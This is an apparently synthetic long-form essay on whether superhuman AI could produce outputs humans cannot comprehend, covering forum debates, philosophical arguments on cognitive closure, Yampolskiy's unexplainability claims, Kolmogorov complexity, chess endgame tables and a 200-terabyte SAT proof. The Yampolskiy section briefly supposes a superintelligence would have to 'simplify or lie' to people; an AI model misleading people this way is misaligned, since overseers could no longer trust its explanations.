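# Whether superhuman AI could produce outputs that humans cannot comprehend

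## What does it mean to say that humans cannot comprehend an AI's output?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is superhuman at a task when it does that task better than the best people. Chess programs have beaten world champions since the 1990s, and AI systems now also write mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check. As AI becomes superhuman at more tasks, there is growing worry that people will be unable to understand its outputs. Someone who consults a better mathematician can normally ask for an explanation and, with enough effort, follow it. If the mathematician is a machine far beyond any human, it might give no explanation, or one that nobody can understand.

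Whether superhuman AI could produce outputs that humans cannot comprehend depends a good deal on what "output" and "comprehend" mean. An output, here, is anything an AI delivers, such as a proof, program, design, plan or piece of text. Comprehending an output means understanding why it works, well enough to explain it, predict how changes would affect it and reuse its ideas. This is a demanding standard, which most people do not meet even for household appliances such as their refrigerators.

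### Bounded or unbounded?

In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong, David Manheim asked which of two pictures of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in every area) is right. In the bounded picture, its work would be like superhuman chess. People can replay the games of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and mostly follow them, even though the style is alien. In the unbounded picture, a superintelligent composer might write music that sounds like static to us but has a brilliant structure no human brain can take in. Listeners could not tell whether it was genius or gibberish. Manheim did not know whether intelligence can reach that level, but he thought the answer mattered for how an AI takeover would unfold.

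The post also gives a city as a middle case. An AI-designed city would be a bad one if its residents could not find their way around it, so there is some pressure to make anything people have to live in or operate understandable. But people only need to understand it well enough to use it. Subway riders, for example, do not need to know why the lines run where they do. A vaccine or an alloy does not need to be understandable even to that extent.

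The replies disputed both of the main examples. The pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out that nobody can follow the best play in some chess positions. Computers have compiled endgame databases, which list the best move in every position with only a few pieces left, and a database can lead to checkmate in fifty moves by a route that makes no sense to a human player. This objection to the bounded picture is stronger than it first seems, because play from a database is perfect, so chess is as bounded there as it can be, and people still cannot follow it. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that intelligence has ceilings in some domains, such as predicting the behavior of a human brain. If so, those ceilings would limit what an AI could do, but they would not settle how much of it people could understand.

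Manheim answered that the databases come from exhaustive search, which takes no special intelligence and becomes hopeless in larger spaces such as the possible designs of a virus. That reply seems fair about where AI's advantage will lie, but chess still fails as an example of a domain where humans can follow everything.

The music example was less convincing. Gwern noted that one can test apparent static for structure without understanding it, by seeing whether other algorithms can predict or compress it, which they cannot do with real noise. Manheim conceded that the analogy was weak, since people can also make patterns that nobody can intuit. He asked instead whether there are important domains with solutions that a superintelligence could understand robustly and humans could not. The suggested candidates were a cure for ageing and the long-range manipulation of other people. This question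 is better than the original, but it still depends on what "understand" means.

### The output and the reasoning behind it

People can sometimes understand an AI's output without knowing how the AI arrived at it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played a famous move 37 in their second game. Any beginner could see where the stone was placed and confirm that the move was legal, but experts were puzzled about why AlphaGo chose it.

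People can also understand how an output was produced without understanding the output itself. A programmer can explain in a few sentences how to build a chess endgame database, which involves listing every checkmate and then working backwards one move at a time, but the resulting lines of play are opaque.

Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, often write out their reasoning before giving an answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. It is legible if a person with the relevant background can read it, and faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. A reader cannot tell whether it is faithful from the clarity of the text alone.

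### Using, checking, explaining, producing

A person might be able to do at least four things with an output: use it, check that it is correct or works, explain it, and produce something like it. People can often do some of these without the others. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and trials show that it helps, but researchers still argue about how. Lithium can therefore be used and checked without being explained. A patient who takes the pill only uses it, and relies on other people to check that it works.

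Being able to produce a solution and being able to explain it are separate abilities. Skycak, in *Q&A*, discusses a question about students who find solutions intuitively but cannot write them up as proofs. Many mathematicians, conversely, can explain a proof they would never have found. *Navigating Cities and Understanding Proofs (2011)* distinguishes proofs that are hard to discover from proofs that are hard to follow, and compares the difficulty of following a proof to getting lost in Washington, where the main streets run diagonally.

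Mathematicians can now verify a proof without understanding it. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from the axioms, even if no human has read any of the argument. This check does not explain why the theorem is true.

Saying that humans cannot comprehend an AI's output means only that they cannot explain it. They may still use it daily and be certain that it works. How much the missing explanation matters depends on what the output is for. *ICPC25 Keynote (2025)*, a talk about software developers, asks of AI-written code, "How much understanding is still necessary?" People probably need to understand very little of a script that they run once and throw away, but they need to understand much more of a program that they must repair for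 ten years.

### What understanding a program consists of

Programs are a good place to look for a more exact account of comprehension, because people have always had to understand one another's code. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, November 27, 2026) responds to complaints that a batch of AI proofs from OpenAI gave no insight. Letovsky, who is not a mathematician, wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on what it would take to automate the understanding of programs, and thinks the lessons may carry over to proofs, since a proof in Lean is in effect a program.

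Part of the thesis analyzed transcripts of programmers thinking aloud as they maintained software. Another part described a system that recognized motifs, which are patterns that recur in code. The system translated a program into lambda calculus, a minimal notation for functions, and searched through equivalent ways of writing it for motifs from a library. It then replaced each occurrence with a call to a named subroutine, so the rewritten program did the same job in fewer and more familiar terms. On this view, understanding a program means re-expressing it in concepts one already has.

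*Abstraction and Comprehension Continued (2018)* gives the example of a few lines of code that go through a list and involve at least twelve separate operations. An experienced programmer sees "if not in, then append" and immediately reads it as "keep unique values", which leaves less to keep in mind. A novice reading the same code can follow every step and still fail to put the steps together.

Letovsky therefore proposes measuring a proof by its size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. A concept already in the library takes the reader almost no extra effort. New definitions also help. If a 40-line pattern occurs 25 times in a proof, writing it out each time takes 1,000 lines, while defining it once and calling it by name takes about 65. An AI that never introduces such definitions will produce a long, repetitive proof, even when an equivalent and much more readable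 version exists. An unreadable proof is thus fairly weak evidence that people cannot understand the result, since the proof may just be badly written.

Letovsky expects readers to resist the idea that comprehensibility depends only on size, and replies that elegance, symmetry and abstraction often reduce size anyway. But programmers also write very short code, using only standard commands, that colleagues find maddening to read because they can't tell what each piece is for. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, had already emphasized purpose. They argue that maintainers go wrong when they rely on purely local clues, and that the more completely and correctly they understand a program, the more likely their modifications are to be right. Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of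 planning and similarly argue that to understand a proof is to rationally reconstruct its underlying plan. A reader who has the plan knows what each lemma is for, and so has some idea what would break if it were removed.

An account of comprehension should probably include both compression and plans. Humans cannot comprehend a fifty-move mate from an endgame database by either standard, because it has no familiar motifs that would let them shorten it and no plan they could reconstruct beyond the fact that each move leads to mate as fast as possible.

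### Kinds of incomprehension

People can fail to understand an output for different reasons, and some of these are easier to fix than others. An output is incomprehensible in practice if people could learn to understand it but are prevented by its length, the time or cost required, or a lack of background knowledge. It is incomprehensible in principle if no human could understand it with any amount of time, teaching and tools.

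| Kind | Example | In practice or in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet explained | A chess endgame that a strong player cannot win today and masters tomorrow | In practice |
| Too long to read | A program of several million lines | In practice |
| Lacking a short explanation | A fifty-move mate from an endgame database | Probably in principle, for AI as well as people |
| Needing concepts people lack | A nuclear plant, for a visitor from the 16th century | In practice, if someone can teach the concepts |
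| Beyond any human mind | No confirmed case; compare a mortgage contract, for an ant | In principle |

The example in the first row is real. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes how the young Peter Leko, later a leading grandmaster, was sure he could win an endgame against a database but failed. He worked out the winning method lying in bed in the dark, announced it at breakfast the next day, and then played it flawlessly.

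A different problem arises when an output has no short explanation. A brute fact is a truth with no explanation much shorter than the calculation that establishes it. Gwern compared this to the billionth digit of pi, which can be computed, but there is no further explanation of why it is that digit. A better mind would not see anything here that humans miss.

In the same thread, one commenter argued that a person from the 16th century could learn to understand nuclear technology from textbooks that broke down each concept, though not from a day's visit to a nuclear plant. The commenter argued that most powerful AI inventions could be taught in the same way. Manheim objected that this assumes the conclusion, because a cure for ageing designed by a superintelligence might look like a random set of actions that happens to work, with nothing in it that resembles engineering.

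People tend to use other species to illustrate what lies beyond any human mind. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, uses ants to argue that a superintelligent AI would be hard to instruct sensibly, whether or not it would obey. No amount of teaching would enable an ant to understand a mortgage contract. The analogy helps explain what it would mean for something to be beyond human comprehension, but it does not establish that anything is beyond people in the same way.

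All five feel much the same to the person experiencing them. On the evening of the defeat, Leko could not have known whether the ending had a method or was a brute fact with no further explanation. Another commenter similarly suggested that there may be an elegant way of understanding the long database wins that nobody has written down.

### Which humans?

"Humans cannot comprehend it" also leaves open which humans are meant. A layperson given a long machine-written proof in number theory will not understand even the statement being proved, but that is true of most number theory written by people. A single expert might follow parts of the proof but not live long enough to finish it. A whole field working for decades can divide the labor, invent definitions and write textbooks, and may come to understand far more than any member could have alone. Accumulated teaching accounts for nearly everything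 that separates a modern physicist from a Stone Age hunter. *Why do people think humans are stupid*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes the observation that human mental capacities are essentially what they were 20,000 years ago.

The example of the 16th-century visitor has this ambiguity. Someone objected that the average person of the time was illiterate and could barely add, so nuclear physics could not be explained to them. The reply was that one could test a version of this by finding someone illiterate today and paying for their education up to university level. The objection is about what a person can understand now, and the reply is about what the same person could learn to understand, so they can both be right.

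The most generous reading of "human" includes people using tools. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) links written proofs to formal versions of them, so that readers can explore an argument that is hard to understand by simply reading it. An AI that answers questions about its own proof would go further, but the reader would then depend on the AI to explain the proof well and honestly.

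There is little reason to assume that an AI able to find a proof could also explain it easily. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against ranking minds on a single line from subhuman to superhuman. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them into one score. Humans are good at vision and language but poor at arithmetic, fast reading and holding many things in mind at once, which is why length alone can stop us from understanding a proof. AI systems have a different architecture and different origins, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect them to be superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, and to combine brilliant insight with errors that few people would make.

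A system can be superhuman at proving theorems and mediocre at explaining them, because a good explanation requires knowing what the reader already understands and where they will get stuck. A commenter on Manheim's post suggested that the chess endgames may look inscrutable because no AI has yet been good enough at modeling human readers to write the textbook.

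## Could anything be beyond human understanding in principle?

No one has confirmed a case of something that no human could understand, so the debate has relied on general arguments from biology, computer science and mathematics. Many of these arguments are older than today's AI systems.

### Limits in other animals, and in people

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), argued that human minds have limits of a kind that we readily accept in other animals. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property or theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, although electrons are real. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats cannot, humans can grasp some things that monkeys cannot, and McGinn sees no reason to assume that the series ends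 with humans.

A mind that cannot grasp an explanation might still notice that one is missing. McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives, as David Hume thought human minds did. That mind could never think of atoms, so it would never arrive at the right physics, but it might see that the behavior of solid objects needs explaining and be permanently puzzled. People could be in the same position on other questions.

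McGinn admits that these comparisons show only that closure is possible. To argue for a real case, he turns to how the brain produces consciousness. Introspection acquaints us with conscious states but does not show how they depend on the brain. Observing the brain shows us objects and processes in space, and the theoretical concepts we develop from these observations are of the same general kind, as when we think of molecules as very small objects. McGinn concludes that neither introspection nor observation of the brain could ever give us the concept that connects consciousness to the brain.

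McGinn also distinguishes relative from absolute closure. A problem is relatively closed if some minds can solve it and others can't, as elementary arithmetic is closed to armadillos but not to people, and absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it. McGinn leaves open which kind applies to consciousness, but he thinks larger brains would not help our descendants if they still formed concepts from perception and introspection. If he is right, an AI could be far more intelligent than people and still be unable to explain consciousness, while a mind that formed its concepts in a very different way might find the problem easy.

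In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) reply that McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding. People understand a theory psychologically when it makes intuitive sense to them. They understand part of the world representationally when they have an accurate and connected account of it. Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the earth at the center, makes intuitive sense but is false. Quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in two places at once, which people may never find intuitive, but physicists can still use the theory to describe particles accurately. McGinn's evidence is mostly that thinking about consciousness leaves us bewildered, and we might stay bewildered even after scientists had found the right theory.

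This seems a good reply to McGinn's argument about consciousness. People can comprehend a theory that doesn't feel natural to them, as physicists comprehend a good deal of quantum mechanics, however strange they find it. They could also comprehend an equally strange theory from an AI. But Vlerick and Boudry do not claim to have shown that humans can comprehend every true theory.

The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he regards the existence of mysteries as a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that enable us to grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he expects our mental capacities to be enabled and limited in the same way. No amount of training will teach a rat to run a maze in which the correct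 turns depend on prime numbers, because rats lack the concept. Mysteries therefore differ between species. In remarks on chomsky.info (2020), he adds that people should keep pushing against their limits while trying to discover by experiment where those limits lie.

Chomsky also describes how scientists came to accept something they found inconceivable. Galileo and his contemporaries thought a theory was intelligible only if a craftsman could, in principle, build a machine that worked the same way, with parts that push against each other. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton himself considered absurd. Later physicists stopped asking for a mechanism and settled for theories they could understand, even though they could not picture the world those theories described. People might treat an AI's discoveries similarly, and after a generation or two hardly notice that they had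 lowered their standards.

The biological argument makes it likely that human minds have some limits, but it does not show where they are. Unlike rats, people have writing, schools and instruments, and Chomsky himself points out that instruments sometimes let people match the navigation of ants and bees. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine? (2022)* questions whether language and mathematics have freed people from the limits of their biology. It argues that human language is severely limited and that mathematics may be too, since people ultimately formulate it in language.

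### Yampolskiy's two claims

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that there are limits to human understanding of AI in particular. He presents two claims as impossibility results. The first, unexplainability, is that some decisions of an advanced AI have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation.

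The argument for unexplainability starts from the size of neural networks, the type of program behind most current AI. A network's decision can depend on billions of numerical weights. An explanation that listed them all would just copy the network without helping anyone understand it, and one that left some out would be inaccurate. Yampolskiy gives the example of a mortgage system that considers a hundred facts about each applicant. It could report the two most important ones, but the other 98 also contributed, and a decision based on only those two might have been different.

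Yampolskiy then generalizes by comparing explanation to lossless compression, which shortens a file so that the original can be recovered exactly. One can encode any decision, together with the system that made it, as a whole number. Provably, no method can shorten every number, so some decisions will have no explanation shorter than the system itself. An AI could make only decisions it can explain, but it would sometimes have to pass over better ones.

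The theorem is correct, but it shows only that some numbers cannot be shortened, not that the numbers encoding real AI decisions are among them. The argument also depends heavily on requiring explanations to be completely accurate. Yampolskiy says that an explanation must keep all the information relevant to the decision, but what is relevant depends on what someone wants to know. For example, it might be exactly true that the applicant would have got the mortgage with $5,000 more in annual income. That would not describe the whole network, but it would answer most applicants' question.

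Yampolskiy argues for incomprehensibility by treating the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that it was correct. A chess program, for example, could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. Proofs can be arbitrarily long and complex, so some will be beyond any person's ability to understand. He adds that understanding requires a certain level of intelligence, and cites average scores on the quantitative part of a graduate admissions test, which are higher for students aiming for mathematical sciences (163) than for those interested in history (148). The gap between a superintelligence and an adult might be larger than the gap between an adult and a five-year-old who asks where babies come from, so the AI would have to simplify or lie.

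In the first argument, "explanation" means a full account of how the network reached its decision, and in the second it means a proof that the decision was right. The forced checkmate is a short and completely accurate explanation of why the sacrifice works, even though it leaves out every weight in the network. Many decisions that can't be explained in the first sense could therefore have excellent explanations in the second.

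The remaining arguments for incomprehensibility also fall short of proof. Yampolskiy predicts a barrier at concepts that require an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored so high. But IQ compares people with one another. A score of 250 is ten standard deviations above average on the usual scale, and no concept is known to require such a score. He also relies on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He argues that if decisions correspond to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, some decisions must be unexplainable. However, the theorem applies to any reasoner working from those axioms, including an AI, and it does not suggest that an AI's decisions will correspond to the unprovable statements. Yampolskiy grants that the correspondence might not preserve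 the meaning of the decisions.

Yampolskiy also argued in earlier work that people could never fully understand some possible minds, because a human brain has only finitely many possible states and those minds have many more. This is true if fully understanding a mind means storing a complete copy of it, but meteorologists can understand a storm without tracking every molecule.

Yampolskiy's paper gives plausible reasons to expect incomprehension but does not prove that it is unavoidable. At one point he says that people would fail "in practice", even if they could succeed with infinite time. That conclusion is much weaker than the impossibility results he announces, but it is easier to believe.

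### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that can be explained. He gave his reasons in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch* (2022).

The argument begins with a simple imaginary machine that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936 and modeled on a person calculating with pencil and paper. He showed that a single such machine could do the work of all the others if someone gave it the right instructions. Computer scientists call this machine universal. A laptop is universal except that its memory is finite, and so is a patient person with a rulebook and a pencil. Deutsch also holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including whatever happens in an alien's brain or an AI's chips.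 If he is right, people could perform any computation that a superintelligence could, apart from differences in speed and memory, which they can make up by building machines.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch argues that understanding them would not take a special kind of hardware. He says that a specialized part of the brain can only be another computer, connected to the rest by electrical and chemical signals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job for someone who lacked that part.

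Deutsch also thinks that claims about incomprehensible concepts are bad explanations, because one could say the same of anything. He compares them to the theory that someone has just replaced Patel with a robot that has a few minutes of prepared conversation. No experiment would refute this at once, but that is no reason to believe it. Deutsch accepts that some things are impossible. For instance, mathematicians have proved that certain questions are undecidable, and can explain why. He wants an equally specific reason for thinking that a concept is beyond human understanding.

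Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* objects that evolution designed us to reproduce, so it would be irrational to expect animals like us to understand everything. It adds that physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works, even though most of them cannot make sense of it. The evolutionary objection is a good reason to expect some limits, but evolution did not design us to do calculus either, so the objection cannot establish whether a particular theory is beyond our understanding.

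Chomsky replies to Deutsch that an infinite quest for better explanations could still leave things out, just as the infinitely many English sentences include no Greek ones. This is a good reply to the claim that endless progress must eventually cover everything, but it does not answer the argument from computers, because a universal computer can carry out every computation that any other computer can. If Deutsch's case has a gap, it is in the step from being able to compute something to being able to understand it.

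### Following the steps

A 1980 thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle illustrates this gap. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he answers them by following the rules for manipulating the symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean. Some philosophers replied that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese, but even they usually agree that the man, who is the human in the example, does not.

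A person could do the same with a language model. A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word or part of a word it writes. Doing one operation per second without sleeping, a person would need more than 6,000 years to produce one short word. They would have performed the same computation as the model, but would still not know why the model produced that word.

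So being able to carry out any computation does not guarantee being able to understand it, and Deutsch does not claim that it does. He told Patel that the argument has a hardware half and a software half, and that a mind also needs the right program. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch said that the main thing missing from a universal machine is knowledge. In the same conversation, the psychologist Steven Pinker noted that such a machine may need an arbitrary amount of time and computing power to do what it can do in theory.

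The theorem about computers therefore supports only the claim about hardware. The claim that humans already have software that can understand any explanation is an additional conjecture. Deutsch describes his view as a philosophical theory that no experiment could disprove.

Patel said that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people may be unable to find the expiry date on a driver's license, and asked Deutsch whether these adults could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, unless they had something like brain damage. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Patel answered that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that some of the differences between people are innate. Deutsch thought the cause might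 be something researchers had not measured, such as how adults respond to a trait the twins share.

Deutsch is right that people can learn far more than their circumstances let them show. But his answer to the twin studies relies on an influence that nobody has identified, even though he asks his opponents for specific explanations. If people differ innately in what they can understand within a lifetime, human minds have limits in practice, and it becomes less obvious that the most able people have no limits.

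### The person or the tool?

Memory and lifespan are the easiest limits to demonstrate. Some routing problems, for example, would take a person longer than the age of the universe to solve. Deutsch accepts both limits but argues that tools extend what we can do. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he writes that people have used pencil and paper to understand the world for centuries, and that computers continue this practice.

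Someone doing long division on paper stores the intermediate results there but still understands the calculation. They know what each line is for and could explain the method to a child. If the same person asks an AI to design a drug, and asks it again whenever anything changes, the AI may be the only one that understands the design. Most uses of AI will fall somewhere between these two cases. A practical test of the person's understanding is to take the tool away, leave them their notes, and see how much they can still explain, predict and reuse.

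Some defenders of universality count very powerful tools as means of human understanding. A review of Deutsch's book, published on the personal website Fourmilab, says people can in principle explain everything, and includes among their means "eventually perhaps our own intellectually transcendent descendents". If those descendants are superhuman AIs, then whatever the AIs understand would count as something humans can understand. The claim would then be true, but it would not help a person who cannot make sense of an AI-written proof.

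Connecting the computer directly to the brain raises a related difficulty. An augmented person might really understand the proof, and perhaps we should still call them human. But Deutsch also told Patel that apes could probably run a fully human intellect if someone made the necessary changes to their neurons. If changes on that scale are allowed, quantum theory is not beyond apes in principle either. Deutsch would say that people differ from apes because they already have the universal program, but this is the unproven part of his argument, and the argument from computers does not prove it.

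### Most strings have no short description

Mathematicians have proved one kind of limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, such as a string of zeros and ones, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. The complexity depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. Kolmogorov complexity is similar to Letovsky's proposal to measure a proof by its size, without a library of familiar concepts to start from.

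Most strings have high complexity, and one can show this by counting. Consider strings of 20 bits, where each bit is a zero or a one. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, of them. A program that shortens one of these strings by more than 10 bits can have at most 9 bits itself. Counting the empty program, there are only

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

programs of 9 bits or fewer, and each produces at most one string. At most 1,023 of the 1,048,576 strings can therefore be shortened by more than 10 bits, which is slightly less than 1 in 1,024.

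The same holds for longer strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but only 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1 programs that are more than 10 bits shorter, so fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings can be shortened by that much. Fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. Nearly every long string therefore has no description much shorter than itself.

This limit applies to every mind, so it gives AI no advantage over people.

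Useful inventions also differ from random strings. A random list of machine parts would almost certainly do nothing. Inventions have to work, and people or AI systems have to find them, which is much easier when a design has regularities. Engineers reuse standard components, and the same laws of physics apply to all of them. Most possible strings have no short description, but that is little reason to think the same of the few that encode a working engine or a vaccine.

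Kolmogorov complexity is different from difficulty of understanding. Engineers generate encryption keys at random so that the keys have no short description, but anyone who knows cryptography can explain what a key does and why another random key would work equally well. The measure also doesn't count how long a program takes to run, so it is low even for chess endgame databases, whose play is opaque. Yampolskiy quotes earlier researchers who made much the same point, that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information and not how hard the information is to understand.

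Also, no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs that string. If an AI's design looks like a random collection of parts, people cannot in general prove that it has no simpler description, and they might still find one later.

None of this guarantees that useful things have explanations short enough for people to read. Evolution keeps whatever works, including arrangements in which many molecules each have a small effect. An AI that searched for drugs by trial and error could find treatments that work in the same way. They would be far from random, but their shortest explanation might still be too long for anyone to read. Researchers cannot determine mathematically how common such inventions are, so they have to study examples.

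### Who has to prove their case?

People who expect limits often argue that humans were probably only just intelligent enough to build a civilization, since they were the first species on earth to do it. It would be a remarkable coincidence if that much intelligence were also enough to understand everything. On this view, the fact that humans understand far more than other animals doesn't show that their understanding has no limits, because a chimpanzee also understands far more than an ant.

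Deutsch's side can answer that computing has a threshold of this kind, and that it is low. Deutsch points out in the conversation with Walker that the chip in a washing machine is a universal computer. A mechanical adding machine is not universal, however many digits it can handle. Machines past the threshold can all perform the same computations, and better ones are only faster or have more memory. If understanding has a similar threshold, it would not be a coincidence that humans are past it, because anything capable of science would have to be.

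This makes a threshold for understanding conceivable, but it is only an analogy, and it fits rather badly with how ability varies among people. If universality is all or nothing, a line should separate people who have it from those who do not. Deutsch places that line around severe brain damage and says that people just on either side of it would not differ much. That sounds more like a matter of degree, and if understanding is a matter of degree, there could be minds with much greater understanding than ours.

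People who believe some things are beyond human understanding are often asked to name one. This is partly unfair, because describing the thing fully would require understanding it. But as McGinn argues, a mind can recognize a question without being able to grasp the answer, so they can at least suggest candidates. The record of such candidates is mixed. John Locke thought that a true science of matter was out of reach, and McGinn accepts that Locke now looks wrong. McGinn calls the long history of failure to explain consciousness "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". The record is also biased, because people can discover that a predicted limit was mistaken, but if the prediction is correct, the question just stays open.

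"Humans can understand everything" and "no human could ever understand this" are both very strong claims, so neither should be the default. The claim that something is beyond human understanding is much weaker, and biology makes it fairly plausible. But it does not follow that an AI will produce such a thing, or that it will matter to anyone.

People have finite time and memory, and some truths have no short explanation for any mind. Nobody has shown that an AI could have an explanation compact enough for it to use but impossible to teach to any human. The best evidence would come from having experts study superhuman results for years, with the AI's help, and seeing whether they learn to explain them. Even if they succeeded, not every result would be comprehensible in practice. Nobody will ever finish an explanation that takes 6,000 years to work through, even though it is within human reach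 in Deutsch's sense.

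## How could an AI's product outrun human understanding?

Computers have already produced many outputs that nobody can explain, whether or not anything is beyond human understanding in principle. Some came from AI and others from much simpler programs, and they are hard to understand for different reasons. An output may have no short explanation. It may work only as a whole, or depend on patterns people do not notice or facts about the world they do not know. It may also be readable but arrive faster than anyone can read it. More effort would help people understand some of these outputs but not others.

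### Chess wins with no summary

Chess endgame databases, or endgame tables, are the clearest source of brute facts. To build one for king and queen against king, a program first lists every arrangement of the three pieces. Because the board is symmetrical, the program only has to place the lone king on ten squares. That leaves at most 60 squares for the other king and 62 for the queen, or about 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements, each with either side to move.

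The program then labels every position in which Black is in checkmate. Next it finds the positions in which White can move to one of these, and labels them "mate in one". When it is Black's turn, the program labels a position as lost only if every legal move leads to a win for White. It repeats these steps, getting one move further from checkmate each time, until it can label no more positions. The remaining positions are draws.

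Anyone can check a single label by looking at the positions one move away. But the label on a position 200 moves from mate depends on a chain of other labels that runs through an enormous number of positions. Chess players usually shorten such a chain with a plan, like driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that such a plan exists. In the exchange with Manheim, Gwern contrasted the long wins with a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. A fork is a small, self-contained explanation of why a move is good, while a long database win depends on the whole tree of possible continuations.

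The records grew quickly as researchers added pieces. According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), the longest forced win takes just over 30 moves with four pieces, 115 with five, 262 with six and 549 with seven. The physicist Marc Bourzutschky examined the eight-piece endings without pawns and found a maximum of 584, counting moves to the decisive capture rather than to checkmate. Many people had expected more than 1,000 with eight pieces.

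Humans can understand even some very long wins. The 115-move record belongs to the ending of two knights against a pawn, which the Russian analyst Alexey Troitsky had studied in depth by hand, and the tables confirmed much of his work. Without preparation, even the best players can fail to find much shorter wins. ChessBase reports that the world champions Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov once hurriedly tried to win with queen against rook in a tournament press room and failed. The young Leko mastered the same ending overnight. The grandmaster John Nunn later drew general lessons from the tables in several books. Some results that looked like brute facts could therefore be explained, but nobody seems to have found an explanation for the 262-move win.

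The size of the tables supports Manheim's reply that exhaustive search soon becomes hopeless, even for a very intelligent system. ChessBase says that each extra piece has increased the storage required by a factor of more than 100, and the seven-piece tables take up over 18 terabytes even in a compact format. A cleverer program would still have to deal with all those positions. Manheim added that problems that take a huge amount of computation to solve perfectly often have good enough solutions that take little. Finding the shortest route through hundreds of cities is famously hard, but actual traveling salesmen find efficient routes easily.

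This is a good reason to expect few perfect, fully searched solutions outside small games, but a weaker reason to expect an AI's outputs to be understandable. An AI designing an antenna only needs a design that works, and it might find one after trying a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The mathematician Ronald Graham offered a prize for settling whether one can color every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one color. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that this is impossible, because such a coloring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

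There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to color those numbers. This is a number with 2,356 digits, so no computer could try them one at a time. Heule and colleagues turned the problem into a formula in logic instead. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that this step is straightforward for any fixed limit. Each number that appears in a triple gets a variable, which is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 then contributes two conditions:

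(*x*₃ or *x*₄ or *x*₅) and (not *x*₃ or not *x*₄ or not *x*₅)

The first condition requires at least one of the three numbers to be red, and the second requires at least one to be blue. The full formula contains a pair like this for every triple up to the limit. If no choice of true and false satisfies all the conditions, no coloring works.

Programs called SAT solvers search for such choices and can often rule out huge numbers of them at once. Heule and colleagues split the problem into many smaller cases by fixing the colors of some numbers, then ran a solver on each. The work took about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof, which records the solver's deductions, takes up almost 200 terabytes.

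At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 250,000 years to read that much text. Heule and colleagues also published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, which would take about 86 years to read without sleep. But a person would learn very little from reading the certificate, because it only lets a computer reconstruct the full proof.

Other researchers have checked the result more thoroughly than any reader could. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how they regenerated the proof, divided it into a million cases and ran it through a checker that had itself been formally proved correct. The checker took 12 minutes to confirm that the cases covered every possible coloring, and 2,608 days of processor time to confirm that every case failed. The check applies to the original problem only if the formula expresses that problem correctly, which a person can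 verify in an afternoon.

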